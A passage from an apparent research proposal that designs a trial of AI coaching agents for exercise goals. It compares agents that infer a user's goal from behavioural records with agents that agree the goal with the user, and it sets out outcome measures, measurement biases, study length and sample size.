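| **The agent infers the goal from the record** | Ana's runs, bookings and calendar determine both | Her record determines the goal, and she chooses the help |
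| **The agent agrees the goal with the user** | She sets the goal, and the agent tests what gets her out | She sets the goal and chooses the help |

All four versions would use the same language model, offer the same kinds of help and send the same number of messages. To test behavioural data fairly, the versions that infer the goal would use a behavioural model that allows for present bias and missed opportunities. The versions that ask could use alignment dialogues, in which the user and the agent talk through any mismatch. A fifth group would get fixed reminders, to show whether any version improves on them.

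Before meeting the agent, everyone would tell the researchers what they hoped to be doing in six months and which changes in themselves they would welcome. The researchers would then measure three things:

- how well each agent predicts its user's next week
- how many people reach their goal by six months, and still meet it three months after the agent stops
- whether people are glad of the help they had, according to an interviewer who doesn't know their group

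Measuring success against the goal that people write down at the start favours the versions that agree a goal with the user, much as testing by prediction favours the record of behaviour. The interviewer should therefore also ask whether people still hold that goal, and the researchers should report deliberate changes of mind separately from failures. An agent can influence people's later approval, so the researchers would compare that approval with the changes people had said beforehand they would welcome. They would also have to follow up people who quit.

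The length of the study also matters. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a live news service that regularly surveys its continuing readers. The paper reports that almost no published research on recommender systems has followed users' experience over time, or established how long a change takes to have an effect and how long the effect lasts. Nine months is a guess for exercise too, but it at least allows time for a habit to form and for the novelty to wear off.

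The researchers would need about 350 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of people who reach their goal. Every participant in the four main groups counts towards both the comparison of goals and the comparison of help, so those groups would need about 700 people in total. The study would also need people for the reminder group and extra participants to allow for dropouts. PEARL randomised more than 13,000 people, so a trial of this size is feasible.

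If the agents that infer the goal from behaviour predict their users best, but those users reach fewer of their goals and wish the agent had pushed them more, then accurate prediction is a poor test of this kind of help. If instead those users are content, while users of the other agents drop their goals and complain of nagging, then users' behaviour was better evidence of what they wanted than what they said.
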